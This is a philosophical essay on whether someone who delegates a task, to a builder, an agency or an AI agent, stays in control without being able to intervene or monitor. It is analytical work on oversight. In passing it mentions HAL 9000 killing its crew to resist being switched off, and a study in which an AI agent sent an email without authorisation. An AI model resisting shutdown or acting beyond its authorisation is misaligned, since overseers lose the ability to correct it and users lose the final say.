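# Control of a Delegated Task: Must the Principal Be Able to Intervene and Know When To?

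## The question and the distinctions it needs

Control of a delegated task is the control that a person or body keeps over work that others do on their behalf. It matters when homeowners hire builders, legislatures set up agencies, governments send out military drones, and people give errands to AI agents, which are programs that act over many steps towards a goal. The principal is whoever hands over the task, and the delegate is the person, organisation or machine that carries it out. Theorists disagree about what a principal needs to remain in control while the delegate is at work and she is elsewhere. Some think the influence she exerted beforehand can be enough, while others think she must be able to step in and must know when to.

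A household example shows where the views differ. An owner leaves on a six-week expedition while a builder renovates her kitchen to a written plan and budget. Her contact with the site can vary in four ways.

- Full contact: she can call the site, and photographs of the work reach her every day.
- Phone only: she can call, but no reports reach her. (Suppose that her calls go to an answering machine, which the builder plays every evening and obeys. She can give orders, and learns nothing by giving them.)
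- Photographs only: the pictures arrive daily, and she has no means of replying.
- Silence: she can neither call nor receive anything.

With full contact, there is little doubt that she still controls the renovation. With photographs only, she may see the builder tile the wrong wall and be unable to intervene. The phone-only case is odder, because she could halt the work on any evening but has no more reason to do so on one evening than on another. People disagree most about silence. Some will say she still has control, citing the plan, the budget and the care with which she chose the builder, while others will say the builder controls the kitchen until she gets home.

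Some of this disagreement comes from the word "control" itself. In *The contours of control*, a philosophical account of what control is, Shepherd (2013) calls our normal talk of it loose, sometimes helpful and sometimes confused. Some of the disagreement comes from judging control by the result. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is no reason in principle to fear machines. Their main example is the automatic lighting in an office corridor. They think the department controls the lights because its members could reverse the decision to install them, even if there is no switch on the wall. In a footnote, they concede that this intuition probably depends in part on the lights suiting everyone who uses them. The kitchen case works the same way. If the plan contains a mistake, silence looks much worse, although the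 owner can do and know exactly what she could without the mistake.

Other people react to the act of delegating, regardless of the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, participants regretted delegating even when the agent had made no error, and nearly all of them felt regret when it sent an email without authorisation. This suggests that people value having the final say separately from getting a good result, though it does not settle who was in control. Someone who values the final say highly will be quick to say that the absent owner has lost something.

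### Delegating, causing and abandoning

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand work to AI agents, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to a system to execute a task on the user's behalf. Adamo (2023), writing about citizens and states in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, also treats authorisation as central to delegation. A builder hired by a homeowner may take a sledgehammer to her wall, which would be a crime if a stranger did it, and he now owes her that work. Adamo compares delegation with consent, which also makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong. But if the homeowner lets a neighbour cook his own dinner in her kitchen, she has consented without delegating anything to him.

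*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the result, rather than only dividing up a job. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) gives the most exact account of the structure. The principal has a plan that includes the delegate's action, and she delegates that action together with the result it should bring about. She can spell out the action (these tiles, in this pattern), or name only the result (a kitchen that seats six) and leave the delegate to find the action, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call open delegation. Some openness is unavoidable, since any delegate has to adjust its own movements as it goes.

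Under open delegation, the delegate looks after the principal's interests "remotely", without her monitoring or intervention. So the owner's distance is not unusual. People often delegate because they lack the time, skill or local knowledge to be there. Yet Falcone and Castelfranchi also insist that "control cannot be completely lost and delegation cannot be complete", which nearly sums up the dispute.

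They use "weak delegation" for cases in which a person merely relies on what another will do anyway. For example, the owner might plan on the council resurfacing her street before she returns, without having asked it to or received its agreement. This report leaves such cases aside and uses "delegation" to mean authorising another to carry out a task on one's behalf, for one's own end, where the other accepts the task or, if it is a machine, is set to it.

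Delegating a task takes more than causing an outcome. An owner who leaves a tap running causes a flood but delegates nothing. The distinction is harder to draw with machines. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car plant that runs without people once someone has pressed a button, and that cannot stop until it finishes or fails. In one version the robots follow the programmed sequence. In another they find a part missing and redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because their program provided for adaptation from the start. That may be right, but only in the adaptive version does the person who pressed the button leave open how her purpose will be served, so that something other than her settles it. This makes it natural to speak of delegating to a machine, whether or not the machine decides in any deeper sense.

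Delegation also differs from abandonment. An owner who hands the builder her keys and says she no longer cares what happens to the place has given up the goal as well as the work. Political scientists call this abdication when a legislature does it, and they have argued for decades over whether delegation becomes abdication unintentionally. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins asks this about the United States Congress and its agencies. According to Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication?*, many scholars conclude that delegation becomes abdication because principals and delegates have conflicting interests and principals lack information. Lupia and McCubbins reject that conclusion. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *The Logic of Delegation*, hold that how well authority is delegated matters, not how much.

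The owner in silence has not abandoned her kitchen on purpose. A principal can also give up the checking without giving up the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi, who use "control" narrowly to mean verifying that the work succeeded, list four things a principal can do with that job: leave it to the delegate, give it to a third party, drop it, or keep it. An owner who hires a surveyor for the six weeks has given the checking to a third party. The two views disagree about whether the owner in silence, who still cares about the task, can be as badly placed as someone who has abandoned it.

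### The two conditions

The physical condition requires that the principal can stop, correct or redirect the task while it is under way. The epistemic condition requires that she knows, or can find out in time, what is happening and what an intervention would do.

Both closely resemble conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), where Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues ask what a person overseeing an AI system needs if the oversight is to reduce risk. They require "causal power", the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and "epistemic access", enough knowledge of the situation in which one has to decide. Someone who can only watch the harm happen lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button does not work or an owner whose builder never plays the answering machine. Epistemic access need not be complete. The photographs may show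 the tiles but not the wiring behind them, so long as the owner knows enough for her purposes. Sterz and colleagues also require self-control and fitting intentions, which we can assume the owner has in every variant.

The full-contact variant therefore meets both conditions, at least roughly. The phone-only variant meets just the physical condition, the photographs-only variant just the epistemic condition, and the silent variant neither. Sterz and colleagues propose these as conditions for effective oversight, which aims to reduce risk. We would need a further argument to show that they are also conditions for being in control, and without one we can't conclude that the owner has lost control in the last three variants.

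### Control of what, how much and when

"Control of the renovation" can mean control of the builder, of the work, of the finished kitchen, or of the decision to hire the builder. People who argue about control switch between these meanings, though a person can easily have one kind of control without the others.

Control of the delegate means that he does as she says. Even with a perfectly obedient builder, she may come home to bare walls because the cabinet maker went bankrupt. Control of the task means influence over how the work proceeds. She could have a good deal of it even with a surly builder if the bank released each payment only after a surveyor had approved the previous stage. Control of the outcome requires more. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023), building on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, splits it into two links: the person's action must be under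 her control, and the outcome must respond in the right way to that action. The second link can fail while the first holds, as when she orders the water turned off and the pipe bursts anyway.

Control of the decision to delegate covers whether to hand the task over, on what terms, and whether to take it back. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe a political leader who has access to the process that approved autonomous drones but has no button to shut them down. They say she may be responsible for what the drones do and yet no longer control them. Access to the decision was enough for some form of control in the corridor example, but it is not enough with the drones. They suggest that what counts as control may vary with the context.

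Control also comes in degrees, and Shepherd offers a way to measure them. A batter who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run has got what he intended without controlling it. He lacks the ability to do it again when the pitch comes a little faster or lower. For Shepherd, a person's degree of control is the rate at which she reaches a given level of success across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which she has the intention and tries to carry it out. A darts player who hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 has control of 0.11 at that level. If 46 of his throws land within an inch of it and 82 within five inches, his control at those looser levels is 0.46 and 0.82.

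Shepherd's measure is meant for a person's own behaviour, so applying it to delegation takes some care. Suppose the owner leaves a hundred times with the same plan and the same builder, while the troubles vary: a late delivery, a rotten joist, flu. If eighty trips end with a usable kitchen and thirty with the kitchen she drew, the rates are 0.8 and 0.3. Both rates depend on which troubles are included. A high rate also does not show whose control it measures, since it could be credited to the builder, who shares her intention and was there.

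Lawyers too treat control as partial. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a remark in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, that a principal's control is incomplete in practice because no delegate is an automaton. No principal could therefore meet a standard of perfect control.

Means of control also differ in when the principal uses them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent's run into specification, when the principal sets the task and its limits; action, when the agent works; and inspection, when she reviews what happened and revises the limits for next time. McCubbins similarly separates what Congress can do before an agency decides, such as prescribing its procedures, from what it can do afterwards, such as overturning the decision. The means differ in function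 too. *Trust and control*, a paper on relying on autonomous systems, contrasts "influencing" control, meant to prevent mistakes, with "correction" control, meant to prevent damage once a mistake has occurred.

The owner in silence had every kind of control on the morning she left. In week three she has, at most, what remains of that control. In week seven she can have the walls repainted, but she cannot get the original fireplace back if the builder has smashed it. Tomašev and colleagues include reversibility among the features for judging a delegated task, and the value of regaining control later depends on it. The dispute is about the middle period, when the work is going on without her.

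### The two arguments

The influence argument draws on Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio and on Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020), a book about technologies that people adopt to gain control and then fear will take it away. The strongest form of the argument is as follows.

1. Being in control of a task is a standing that a person can have while someone else does all the controlling, that is, the monitoring and adjusting.
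2. A principal has that standing as long as the influence she set in motion, by choosing the delegate and fixing the instructions, limits and incentives, keeps the delegate's work directed to her aims.
3. Such influence can go on working when she can neither step in nor find out what is happening.
4. So a principal can be in control of a delegated task when neither the physical nor the epistemic condition is met.

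This goes further than Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's 2014 chapter, in which the principal must keep overall control of the system and, in the case of drones, may need a shut-down button.

The intervention argument starts from the work under way.

5. A principal is in control of a task under way only if she can change its course when it departs from her aims.
6. She can do that only if she has the means to stop, correct or redirect it, and knows or can find out in time that there is occasion to and what her intervention would do.
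7. A principal who is far away and does not know what is happening lacks the means, the knowledge or both.
8. So she is not in control of the task, whatever she arranged beforehand, and her delegation has become loss of control.

Work on neighbouring subjects supports premises 5 and 6. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a legal comment according to which a principal's right of control presupposes that she keeps the capacity throughout the relationship to assess the delegate's performance, give instructions and end the arrangement. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, holds that seeing to it that something happens means satisfying oneself that a process is under way to bring it about, checking on that process from time to time, and taking steps if it no longer seems likely to succeed. The comment concerns a legal right and Goodin is writing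 about responsibility, so neither directly establishes the premises.

Under both arguments, the owner is in control when she has full contact, and she does not count as controlling a kitchen she has abandoned. The arguments conflict at premises 2 and 5, over whether the ability to change course is part of control or only one way of securing it. If the builder would depart from the plan on finding a rotten joist, for exactly the reasons the owner would have given, perhaps his responsiveness can substitute for her presence.

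Ignorance raises a separate difficulty because premise 6 treats knowledge as all or nothing, while control seems to come in degrees. The difficulty is sharper in Phone only, where it is unclear how useful the power to overrule is to someone with no idea when to use it. Courts have ruled on principals who were distant and uninformed, and their reasons bear on both conditions. The case of the leader with the drones raises the further question of whether lasting responsibility is evidence of lasting control. Finally, cases involving AI agents resemble the owner's case in their silence. *Babysitting AI Agents* observes that these agents work from vague instructions with considerable discretion, and can fail the person who delegated the task in ways that are hard for her to notice.

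## The view that control persists through influence

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio open their chapter with HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is at first an ideal colleague, fast, dependable and pleasant to talk to, but it malfunctions, and when the crew decide to switch it off, it starts killing them. People likewise swing between admiring robots and fearing them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio attribute some of this fear to the mistaken assumption that anyone who stops directing a task consciously and directly has lost control of it. Their case against that assumption begins with the human body, which people routinely stop directing in this way.

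### Control without controlling

A beginner at tennis has to look at the racket to hit the ball. A good player can leave that job to bodily processes that run without her attention, because she has become better at the game. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio infer that control is a capacity, whereas controlling is an activity. A practised walker has control of her steps because she has mastered walking, and she does not need to supervise her feet. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio contrast her with a mountaineer described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who thinks about every step because he is in exceptional conditions, on icy rocks in the dark.

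They also deny that the activity of controlling is enough for having control. In their example, a security guard watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers got in from underneath. They conclude that she had no real control, allowing that intuitions may differ, though most people will probably agree. But the example is poor evidence against the intervention argument. The guard had no sign of the robbers and no means of stopping them, so someone who thinks control requires knowledge and the power to intervene would also say she lacked it. A thick concrete floor would have protected the bank with nobody watching, but a vibration alarm that told her when to call the police would have protected it too.

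Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then move from the body to machines. A department that installs automatic lights in its corridor has "out-sourced the activity of monitoring", but it has not thereby lost control of the lights. They distinguish a weaker claim, that outsourcing the controlling need not reduce a person's control, from a stronger one, that it may increase it. The lights illustrate the stronger claim, since they make up for lazy and forgetful staff and so give the department more control over its energy consumption. That seems right about the energy, but it is less clear that anyone gains control over a particular lamp. A lecturer who wants the corridor dark for a minute, to look at a comet through the window, could once have switched off the lights but now can't. So when people say that a device has given them more control, they may not mean control of the same thing as before. For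 their purposes, though, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio need only the weaker claim.

They answer two objections to the step from bodies to machines. The first is that a drone can go wrong in ways a body cannot. They reply that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably, since nobody designed them. The second is that we know ourselves in a way we never know a machine. They respond with Freudian slips and with priming experiments in which people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly without realising why. (They make this part of the argument conditional on the experiments being sound, because the replications were already in dispute.) If not knowing what moves us were enough to end control, we would control rather little of what we do.

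This is the chapter's best material against the epistemic condition, but it doesn't apply to an owner who hears nothing from the builder. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that a person *can* learn about priming, much as she can read the manual for a drone, and being able to find out is most of what the epistemic condition requires. When the walker feels ice under her shoe, she starts minding her steps at once, like Harry Frankfurt's driver, who coasts downhill without touching the controls but could use them. She detects the problem through her feet and uses them to correct it, while a builder who cannot reach the owner can neither report a problem nor carry out the owner's correction.

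### A decision that someone can reverse

The chapter therefore supports premise 1 of the influence argument, that a person can be in control while others do the controlling. But it holds that outsourcing the controlling is harmless only if people keep "overall control" of the system that does it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then have to explain what overall control is, if it is neither watching the system nor having a switch.

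On this view, the members keep control in the corridor case because they can reverse the decision, at the next department meeting or at one called specially. If university administrators had imposed the lights and would listen to no one, the members could not claim control, even if they liked the lights and found them useful. People have control only if they have a say in whether the arrangement continues, however good its results.

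Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the members have some control even without an override that returns the lights to manual. They imagine a visitor who complains, reasonably, that a greener system is available. The members could hardly tell her that they could do nothing about it because the lights have no off switch. They would have to admit to some form of control and offer to raise the point at the next meeting.

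The visitor makes the example persuasive, but she also brings the members information. They walk down the corridor every day and would notice if the lights began flashing, and a guest may tell them about something they miss. If the department had moved to another city and nobody ever mentioned the old corridor, the members could still vote, but they would have no occasion to. In the example, the members have no duty to monitor the lights, but they still get most of the benefit of monitoring.

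How often a principal must have the chance to reverse a decision seems to depend on how much can happen between chances. Suppose the department holds no meetings in August. It would be odd to say that its members lose control of the lights on the first of the month and regain it in September. This gap seems harmless because a month of badly timed lights only wastes some electricity. A defender of the silent owner could argue that her absence is a similar gap, since she was free to dismiss the builder until she left and will be free to dismiss him when she gets back. But more can go wrong while she is away, and she may come home to a smashed fireplace.

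### The drones and the missing button

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede that access to the decision is not enough for the political leader with the drones, who also needs a shut-down button. They don't explain how the drones differ from the lights, and the answer strongly affects whether they have reintroduced the physical condition.

The most natural explanation is time. A vote can remove the lights before they do any significant harm, but it is too slow to stop a drone that is about to fire. If that is the reason, the meeting and the button are both means of stopping a task while it is under way, and drones need a faster one. The physical condition would then apply to the corridor too, where a slow procedure happens to satisfy it. On this reading, the concession shows that the 2014 view relied on a power to intervene all along, and does not merely add an exception for weapons. The silent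 owner has no such power for six weeks.

One could reply that, as they suggest, what counts as control varies with context, so perhaps control requires a button in war but not in a kitchen. This would make their two verdicts consistent. But it would help the owner only if her kitchen resembled the corridor in the respect that matters, and if that respect is how much can go wrong before anyone can call a halt, the reply relies on the explanation from time after all.

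The two verdicts may also concern different things. The leader has lost control of the drones, but the chapter leaves open that she controls the policy of using them, which she can still help to reverse. Similarly, the owner might control her arrangement with the builder without controlling what he does on a given day. This form of control is real and worth having, but it is less than control of the task, which is what the influence argument claims.

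The concession doesn't bring back the epistemic condition, at least not explicitly. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio ask for a button, not a screen showing the leader what the drones are doing. Nor do they say that a button would be sufficient. HAL's crew could decide to take back control, and did, but the computer fought them. Any test that relies on reversing a decision also relies on the delegate giving way, which is safe to assume of lights but not of a computer like HAL.

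Military writers have looked for a substitute for intervention. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people can authorise an autonomous system's later actions by a contract made in advance, rather than in real time. The proposal relies on "advance control directives" and is meant for operations that run faster than real time or very slowly. The name recalls the form on which a patient refuses resuscitation. She will be unconscious when the form applies, unable to stop anyone or to know what they are doing, yet people sign such forms to keep some control over how they die. This may be the best everyday example for the influence view. However, Devitt hopes to secure moral and legal responsibility, which the leader with the drones may already have without controlling them.

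### When direct control is better

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend delegating everything. They name their discussion of the dangers after Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who, the jury accepted, was asleep when he drove to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law. They think direct conscious control is preferable when a person has reason to think that the scripts guiding her automatic behaviour conflict with her general goals, or when she has reason to fear that someone else will take over her behaviour while she is not in conscious control and turn it against her interests. They extend both conditions to robots "with due caution".

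Both dangers can arise in the kitchen. A builder who has fitted worktops at the same height for thirty years may, out of habit, do the same for an owner who uses a wheelchair. A supplier may pay him to install cabinets that nobody else will buy. If the owner has reason to expect either, she should stay within reach or hire someone to check.

But this is advice about when to delegate, and it relies on evidence the owner can have before she leaves. That evidence supports only a forecast, whereas the epistemic condition requires a report of what is happening. The forecast is probably good for a builder she has employed five times. If the supplier turns up in week two, however, someone else will be directing the work on her kitchen even though she followed the advice correctly.

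### The control paradox

The 2014 chapter already calls delegation superficially paradoxical, because people do less controlling when they have more control. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci examines the related fear of technologies that people adopted to gain control, using the examples of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, medical AI and video replays for football referees. A chapter on smartphones traces the path from "empowerment to surveillance", and its title distinguishes local control from global control. This distinction is useful for delegation in general, since a device may give its user more control over many small matters while somebody else gains control over her.

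Di Nucci also applies the idea to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better, and many feel that they have lost it. The lack of direct control may be one source of populism, and a better understanding of delegation may be part of the remedy. An election looks rather like the department's meeting, a recurring chance to reverse a decision about who does the work. Between elections, voters are roughly in the position of the owner with photographs only, since they see much of what their representatives do but can't remove them until the next election. If the corridor test is right, voters are still in control, and the populist complaint rests on confusing control with controlling. A voter whose government starts a war two months after an election might not accept that diagnosis, for much the same reason that the leader needed a button.

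A later chapter by Di Nucci, *Too Much Control* (2022), adds that too much control can hinder de-escalation in war and shift blame and guilt onto patients in health care. For example, a government known to control every shot cannot pass one off as an accident, and a patient whose app tracks her blood sugar hour by hour may be blamed for a bad reading. These are reasons for a principal not to want the power to intervene in every case, but she might be wise to give it up and still have less control as a result.

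Voters read newspapers, and the leader with the drones can still attend the meeting. The claim that a principal remains in control when she is uninformed and unable to intervene extends the view beyond these cases, and it needs support from other parts of the philosophy of action.

### Reliable success

Shepherd's account of control as a rate of success supplies some of that support. His definitions do not require the person to watch or interrupt, only to be able to repeat her success when conditions change. Shepherd (2021) keeps this idea in *The Shape of Agency*, where an agent has control over her behaviour when it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans.

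One of the definitions suits delegation particularly well because it measures control against a goal. Shepherd notices that a professional darts player and an amateur may both want to hit the triple-twenty but have quite different plans for doing so, and he therefore lets us measure control against a goal as well as an intention. A builder who replaces a rotten joist that the owner's written plan doesn't mention has departed from her plan but served her goal, so by that measure he has added to her success.

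Suppose again that she goes away a hundred times. On seventy trips nothing unusual happens and the kitchen turns out well. Trouble arises on the other thirty, and a good builder handles twenty of these as she would have wished. Her rate without contact is then 0.90. With full contact she might rescue eight of the remaining ten, raising it to 0.98. A careless builder handles only five of the thirty properly, so her rate without contact is 0.75. If full contact lets her rescue twenty of the other twenty-five, it rises to 0.95. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. On this measure, losing the power to intervene does not eliminate her control, because contact is only one of several contributors to it, and the better the builder, the less contact contributes. An owner who has no contact with the good builder does better than one who tries to phone the careless builder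 but never gets through.

It is harder to say whether the 0.90 is hers. Shepherd distinguishes narrow control, for which only the agent's physical and mental condition varies, from wide control, for which the surroundings vary too. If the builder belongs to the owner's surroundings, a fair measure of her wide control must include trips on which he is ill or a different builder turns up, and her rate will drop unless she is good at choosing builders. In a footnote, Shepherd finds it plausible to count relevant tools as part of an agent's physical constitution. If the builder were like a tool, his skill would stay fixed and would count as hers. That is easier to accept for a tile cutter, or perhaps for simple software, than for a builder, who may quit.

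Shepherd's later book is stricter about what counts as an agent's control. He says that processing in the early visual system is plausibly controlled, but not by the agent, because the states that guide it belong to a part of her and not to her. He also grants that a system can have control, in an engineer's sense, without being an agent. So the owner and her builder might together form a well-controlled system for producing kitchens, and this would leave open whether she controls anything. For her to count as exercising control, her own intention must help produce the result. Shepherd requires that the mental state move things towards the goal at least partly because its content sets out a way to get there. A written plan that the builder follows seems to meet that requirement, though Shepherd has in mind the agent's own movements.

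How the success came about also matters. Shepherd discusses an example of Donald Davidson's in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man gets what he intended, but in a way that would hardly ever work again. Now suppose the builder loses the owner's plan on the first morning and, by coincidence, builds exactly what it showed. The owner is delighted, but her plan did not control the work. Defenders of the influence view should welcome this conclusion, because it distinguishes influence that keeps the work directed to her aims from an initial act that merely happened to turn out well.

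*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further in the same direction. It argues that writers on loss of control rarely establish what control is before they say that people are losing it. It defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and then carry out some process that reliably achieves them, with no need for control *over* anything in particular. Hiring a good builder seems to be such a process. But the definition also includes setting goals, and if the silent owner decides in week three that she would rather have a pantry than a breakfast bar, the builder will go on building the breakfast bar. Most discussion of intervention concentrates on the delegate's mistakes, but a principal also needs to be able to intervene when she changes her mind. Earlier influence that binds the delegate more exactly makes this problem worse, because it holds him more firmly to a goal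 she has given up.

### Acting through someone else

Reliability does not settle whose success it is when a delegated task is done well. The idea of vicarious action addresses this question. An action is vicarious when one person does it on behalf of another, and on one account, the purposes that explain the action can be those of the person who asked for it.

The builder knocks a hole in the kitchen's east wall because the owner wants morning light. He may think the window is a mistake. His own purposes, chiefly earning a living, explain why he took the job, but not why the hole is in the east wall rather than the north. What the owner wants explains that, and it is the point of the work just as it would be if she were doing the work herself. This is why people naturally say that she put in a window.

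This explanation doesn't depend on contact between the owner and the builder. It is as good when she is asleep in a tent as when she is standing in the doorway, even without site reports or phone calls. It also helps with a small problem with Shepherd's measure, which counts only circumstances in which the person tries to reach her goal. In week three the owner doesn't seem to be trying to do anything about her kitchen. But if the builder's work is a way of carrying out her purpose, she is in a sense still trying, through him.

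The account applies to machines with little change. The corridor lights come on so that people can see where they are going, and that purpose belongs to the department, since a sensor has none. With more capable machines, the principal's purposes leave more details unexplained. The leader's purposes explain why there are drones over the border, but they may not explain why a drone struck the second lorry and not the first, if that depended on how its software classified two blurred shapes. The same difficulty arises with a builder who is free to choose the details. The owner's wish for a kitchen that seats six explains the long table, but the builder's own taste explains the green tiles, and if he fits cabinets from a supplier who bribed him, the supplier's purposes explain those. So we can ask how far the principal's purposes explain each detail of the delegate's work, and often they will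 explain only some of that work.

Vicarious action alone is weak evidence of control. A builder who misreads the plan and tiles the wrong wall is still tiling for the owner's sake, so her purpose explains what he does even though he defeats it. Requiring reliable success rules out that case, and requiring that her purposes explain the work rules out a well-run process that has nothing to do with her. Together, the two requirements defend premise 2 better than either the corridor case or the tennis court case. If a builder reliably produces what the owner wants, and does so because she wants it, she is relying on a good deal more than luck while she is away.

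Her opponent can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to control. Someone might leave a house in trust on condition that it remain a library, and then die. Competent trustees may keep the library open for a century because the founder wanted it. The arrangement has both reliability and purpose, but the founder can never again learn or change anything. Lawyers do call this "dead hand control", but few people would say that the founder is in control of the library. Anyone who thinks the silent owner is in control of her kitchen has to say the same of the founder or name something the owner has that the founder lacks. The obvious difference is that the owner will come home and can then take charge again, but she cannot use that ability in week three.

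## The view that control requires being able to step in and knowing when

Neither the owner in week three nor the dead founder of the library is in a position to intervene effectively, but even an idle driver can be. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a man whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity moves it, and he may never touch the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt says the car still moves under the man's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

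The example appeals to defenders of the influence view because the driver has control without controlling anything. Di Nucci uses it this way in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* and calls guidance a passive form of control. But the same paper says that guidance is characterised by a capacity for intervention, correction and inhibition. So one of the best examples of control without controlling relies on an ability that the silent owner has lost.

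### The collapse objection

Suppose the steering and the brakes fail at the top of the hill. The driver sees every bend coming but can do nothing about it, so he has become a passenger, even though the car is following the same road. Now suppose the car is repaired but the windscreen is blacked out. He can turn the wheel but doesn't know when to, and turning it at random would probably put him in a ditch. With both faults at once, he has no way to guide the car. It may still arrive if he pointed it carefully and the road is straight. But Frankfurt's reason for crediting him with guidance has gone, and it is hard to see what else distinguishes him from someone who released the handbrake and hoped the car would arrive.

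The same applies to the owner. Photographs only corresponds to the car with the dead steering wheel, Phone only to the car with the black windscreen, and silence to the car with both faults. The influence view relies on a distinction between being in control and controlling, which it draws from examples such as the practised walker and the department that can vote to remove its lights. In these examples, whoever is doing nothing could act, and would probably notice when to. According to the objection, a principal with neither ability is not in control and has only set something going.

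Frankfurt reaches this verdict because he thinks guidance depends on how the person is related to a movement while it occurs, not on what came before it. The owner's plan, her budget and her choice of builder all came before. The plan is still pinned to the kitchen wall in week three, but the builder now holds the work to it. Frankfurt also allows that behaviour can be purposive without being the agent's own doing. It is purposive when something stands ready to make adjustments that compensate for interference, and that may be a mechanism we cannot identify with the agent, like the one that widens our pupils in the dark. On this account, when the builder finds a rotten joist and replaces it, the builder is guiding the work, not the owner.

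Di Nucci supports the point about antecedents with an example of Donald Davidson's. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His wish caused what he wished for, yet he did not let go intentionally, because he had lost control of his hands. Similarly, an owner's stern instruction to finish by Christmas might make the builder so nervous that he falls off his ladder and brings down the wall she wanted removed. But a defender of the influence view can deny that this was control by requiring, as the previous section suggested, that the earlier influence work reliably. Frightening a builder is not a reliable way to get a wall removed. The example therefore shows that control takes more than causing the right result, but not that the missing element must be a power to intervene.

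Darts also pose a problem for the collapse objection. A player cannot correct a dart once it has left his hand, but on Shepherd's measure he has some control over whether he hits the bullseye, and most people would agree. If control always required being able to alter a thing on its way, nobody could control where a dart lands. Defenders of the intervention view can reply that the player guided his arm until he let go, and that very little can happen to a dart in half a second, whereas a great deal can happen to a kitchen in six weeks. That seems right, but in giving this reply they concede that a person may control an outcome through what she did at the start, even though she does not control the process that leads to it. The collapse objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the owner controls the work while it is going on than against the claim that she has some control over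 how the kitchen turns out.

### What an unused power explains

*Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper critical of Frankfurt's approach, groups it with several others as "mere capacity views". On all of these views, a person controls a movement if she could intervene in it, whether or not she does. They differ over what she must be able to do. Frankfurt requires that she be able to make success more likely when something threatens it. Helen Steward requires a continuing power to prevent, stop, reverse or alter the movement. A dancer who gives no thought to her feet still settles what they do, because she could start directing them at any moment. Levy requires both the capacity and the opportunity to stop and to continue intentionally. The opportunity requirement matters for the owner in her tent. She still knows how to halt a building job, so in a sense she has the capacity, but she has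 no opportunity to use it until she gets home.

According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, Di Nucci's version adds that an action is intentional only if we can reasonably expect the person to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. In the example, a man returns a call from a number he doesn't recognise and reaches a friend who got a new number the day before. He did not call his friend intentionally, but he would have if he had recognised the number, even though his finger movements would have been exactly the same.

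This is useful only for the Phone case. Suppose the owner, on a whim, leaves a message telling the builder to take Thursday off, and he would otherwise have cut through a gas pipe that day. She intentionally stopped the work but did not intentionally prevent an explosion, and it would be odd to praise her control of the site. Someone who can intervene but doesn't know when to may control whether work happens on Thursday without controlling whether the house survives.

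*Agentially Controlled Action* objects that an unused capacity to intervene explains neither control nor action. Its main example is breathing. Most of the time, sensors track the carbon dioxide in the blood, a respiratory centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of each breath, and the person has no part in it. She can also take over, to show impatience or to catch her breath after a run, and this involves other parts of the brain, including the motor cortex. Mere capacity views have to count both kinds of breathing as actions under her control, since she could intervene in both. The paper argues that this is wrong about ordinary breathing, which is controlled by her body rather than by her. It concludes that people control only the movements in which they actually intervene, and adds that they intervene constantly, through small adjustments.

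The respiratory centre is rather like a good builder in that it works towards a goal, responds to trouble and needs no instructions. If a person's ability to take over her breathing does not make an ordinary breath something she does, then perhaps an owner who can reach the builder at any time but never calls is not in control of the renovation either.

But the breathing case does not refute premise 5 of the intervention argument, which says that a principal is in control *only if* she can change the course of the task. Someone can change the course of her breathing but, according to the paper, lacks control of it. The case therefore counts against treating this capacity as sufficient for control, but leaves open whether it is necessary. The paper's positive proposal is harder to accept for delegation, because it would put a principal in control only while she kept adjusting the work, and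 she probably delegated to avoid having to do that. However, the proposal concerns what makes a bodily movement an action. A singer would say that she has excellent control of her breathing, even after learning that her brainstem mostly regulates it when she isn't paying attention to it.

### The herdsman and the posts

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, gives a better answer to the complaint that unused powers explain nothing. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between posts that would damp any sideways push and return it to its path. Nothing pushes the ball, so the posts never do anything. They don't explain why it started rolling or why it is still going straight, but they do explain why it would have kept more or less to its line if something had disturbed it. Pettit calls this the resilience of a pattern, and calls the posts standby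 causes. Similarly, an owner's unused phone may not explain why the kitchen turned out well, but it may explain why the kitchen was protected from some problems that never arose.

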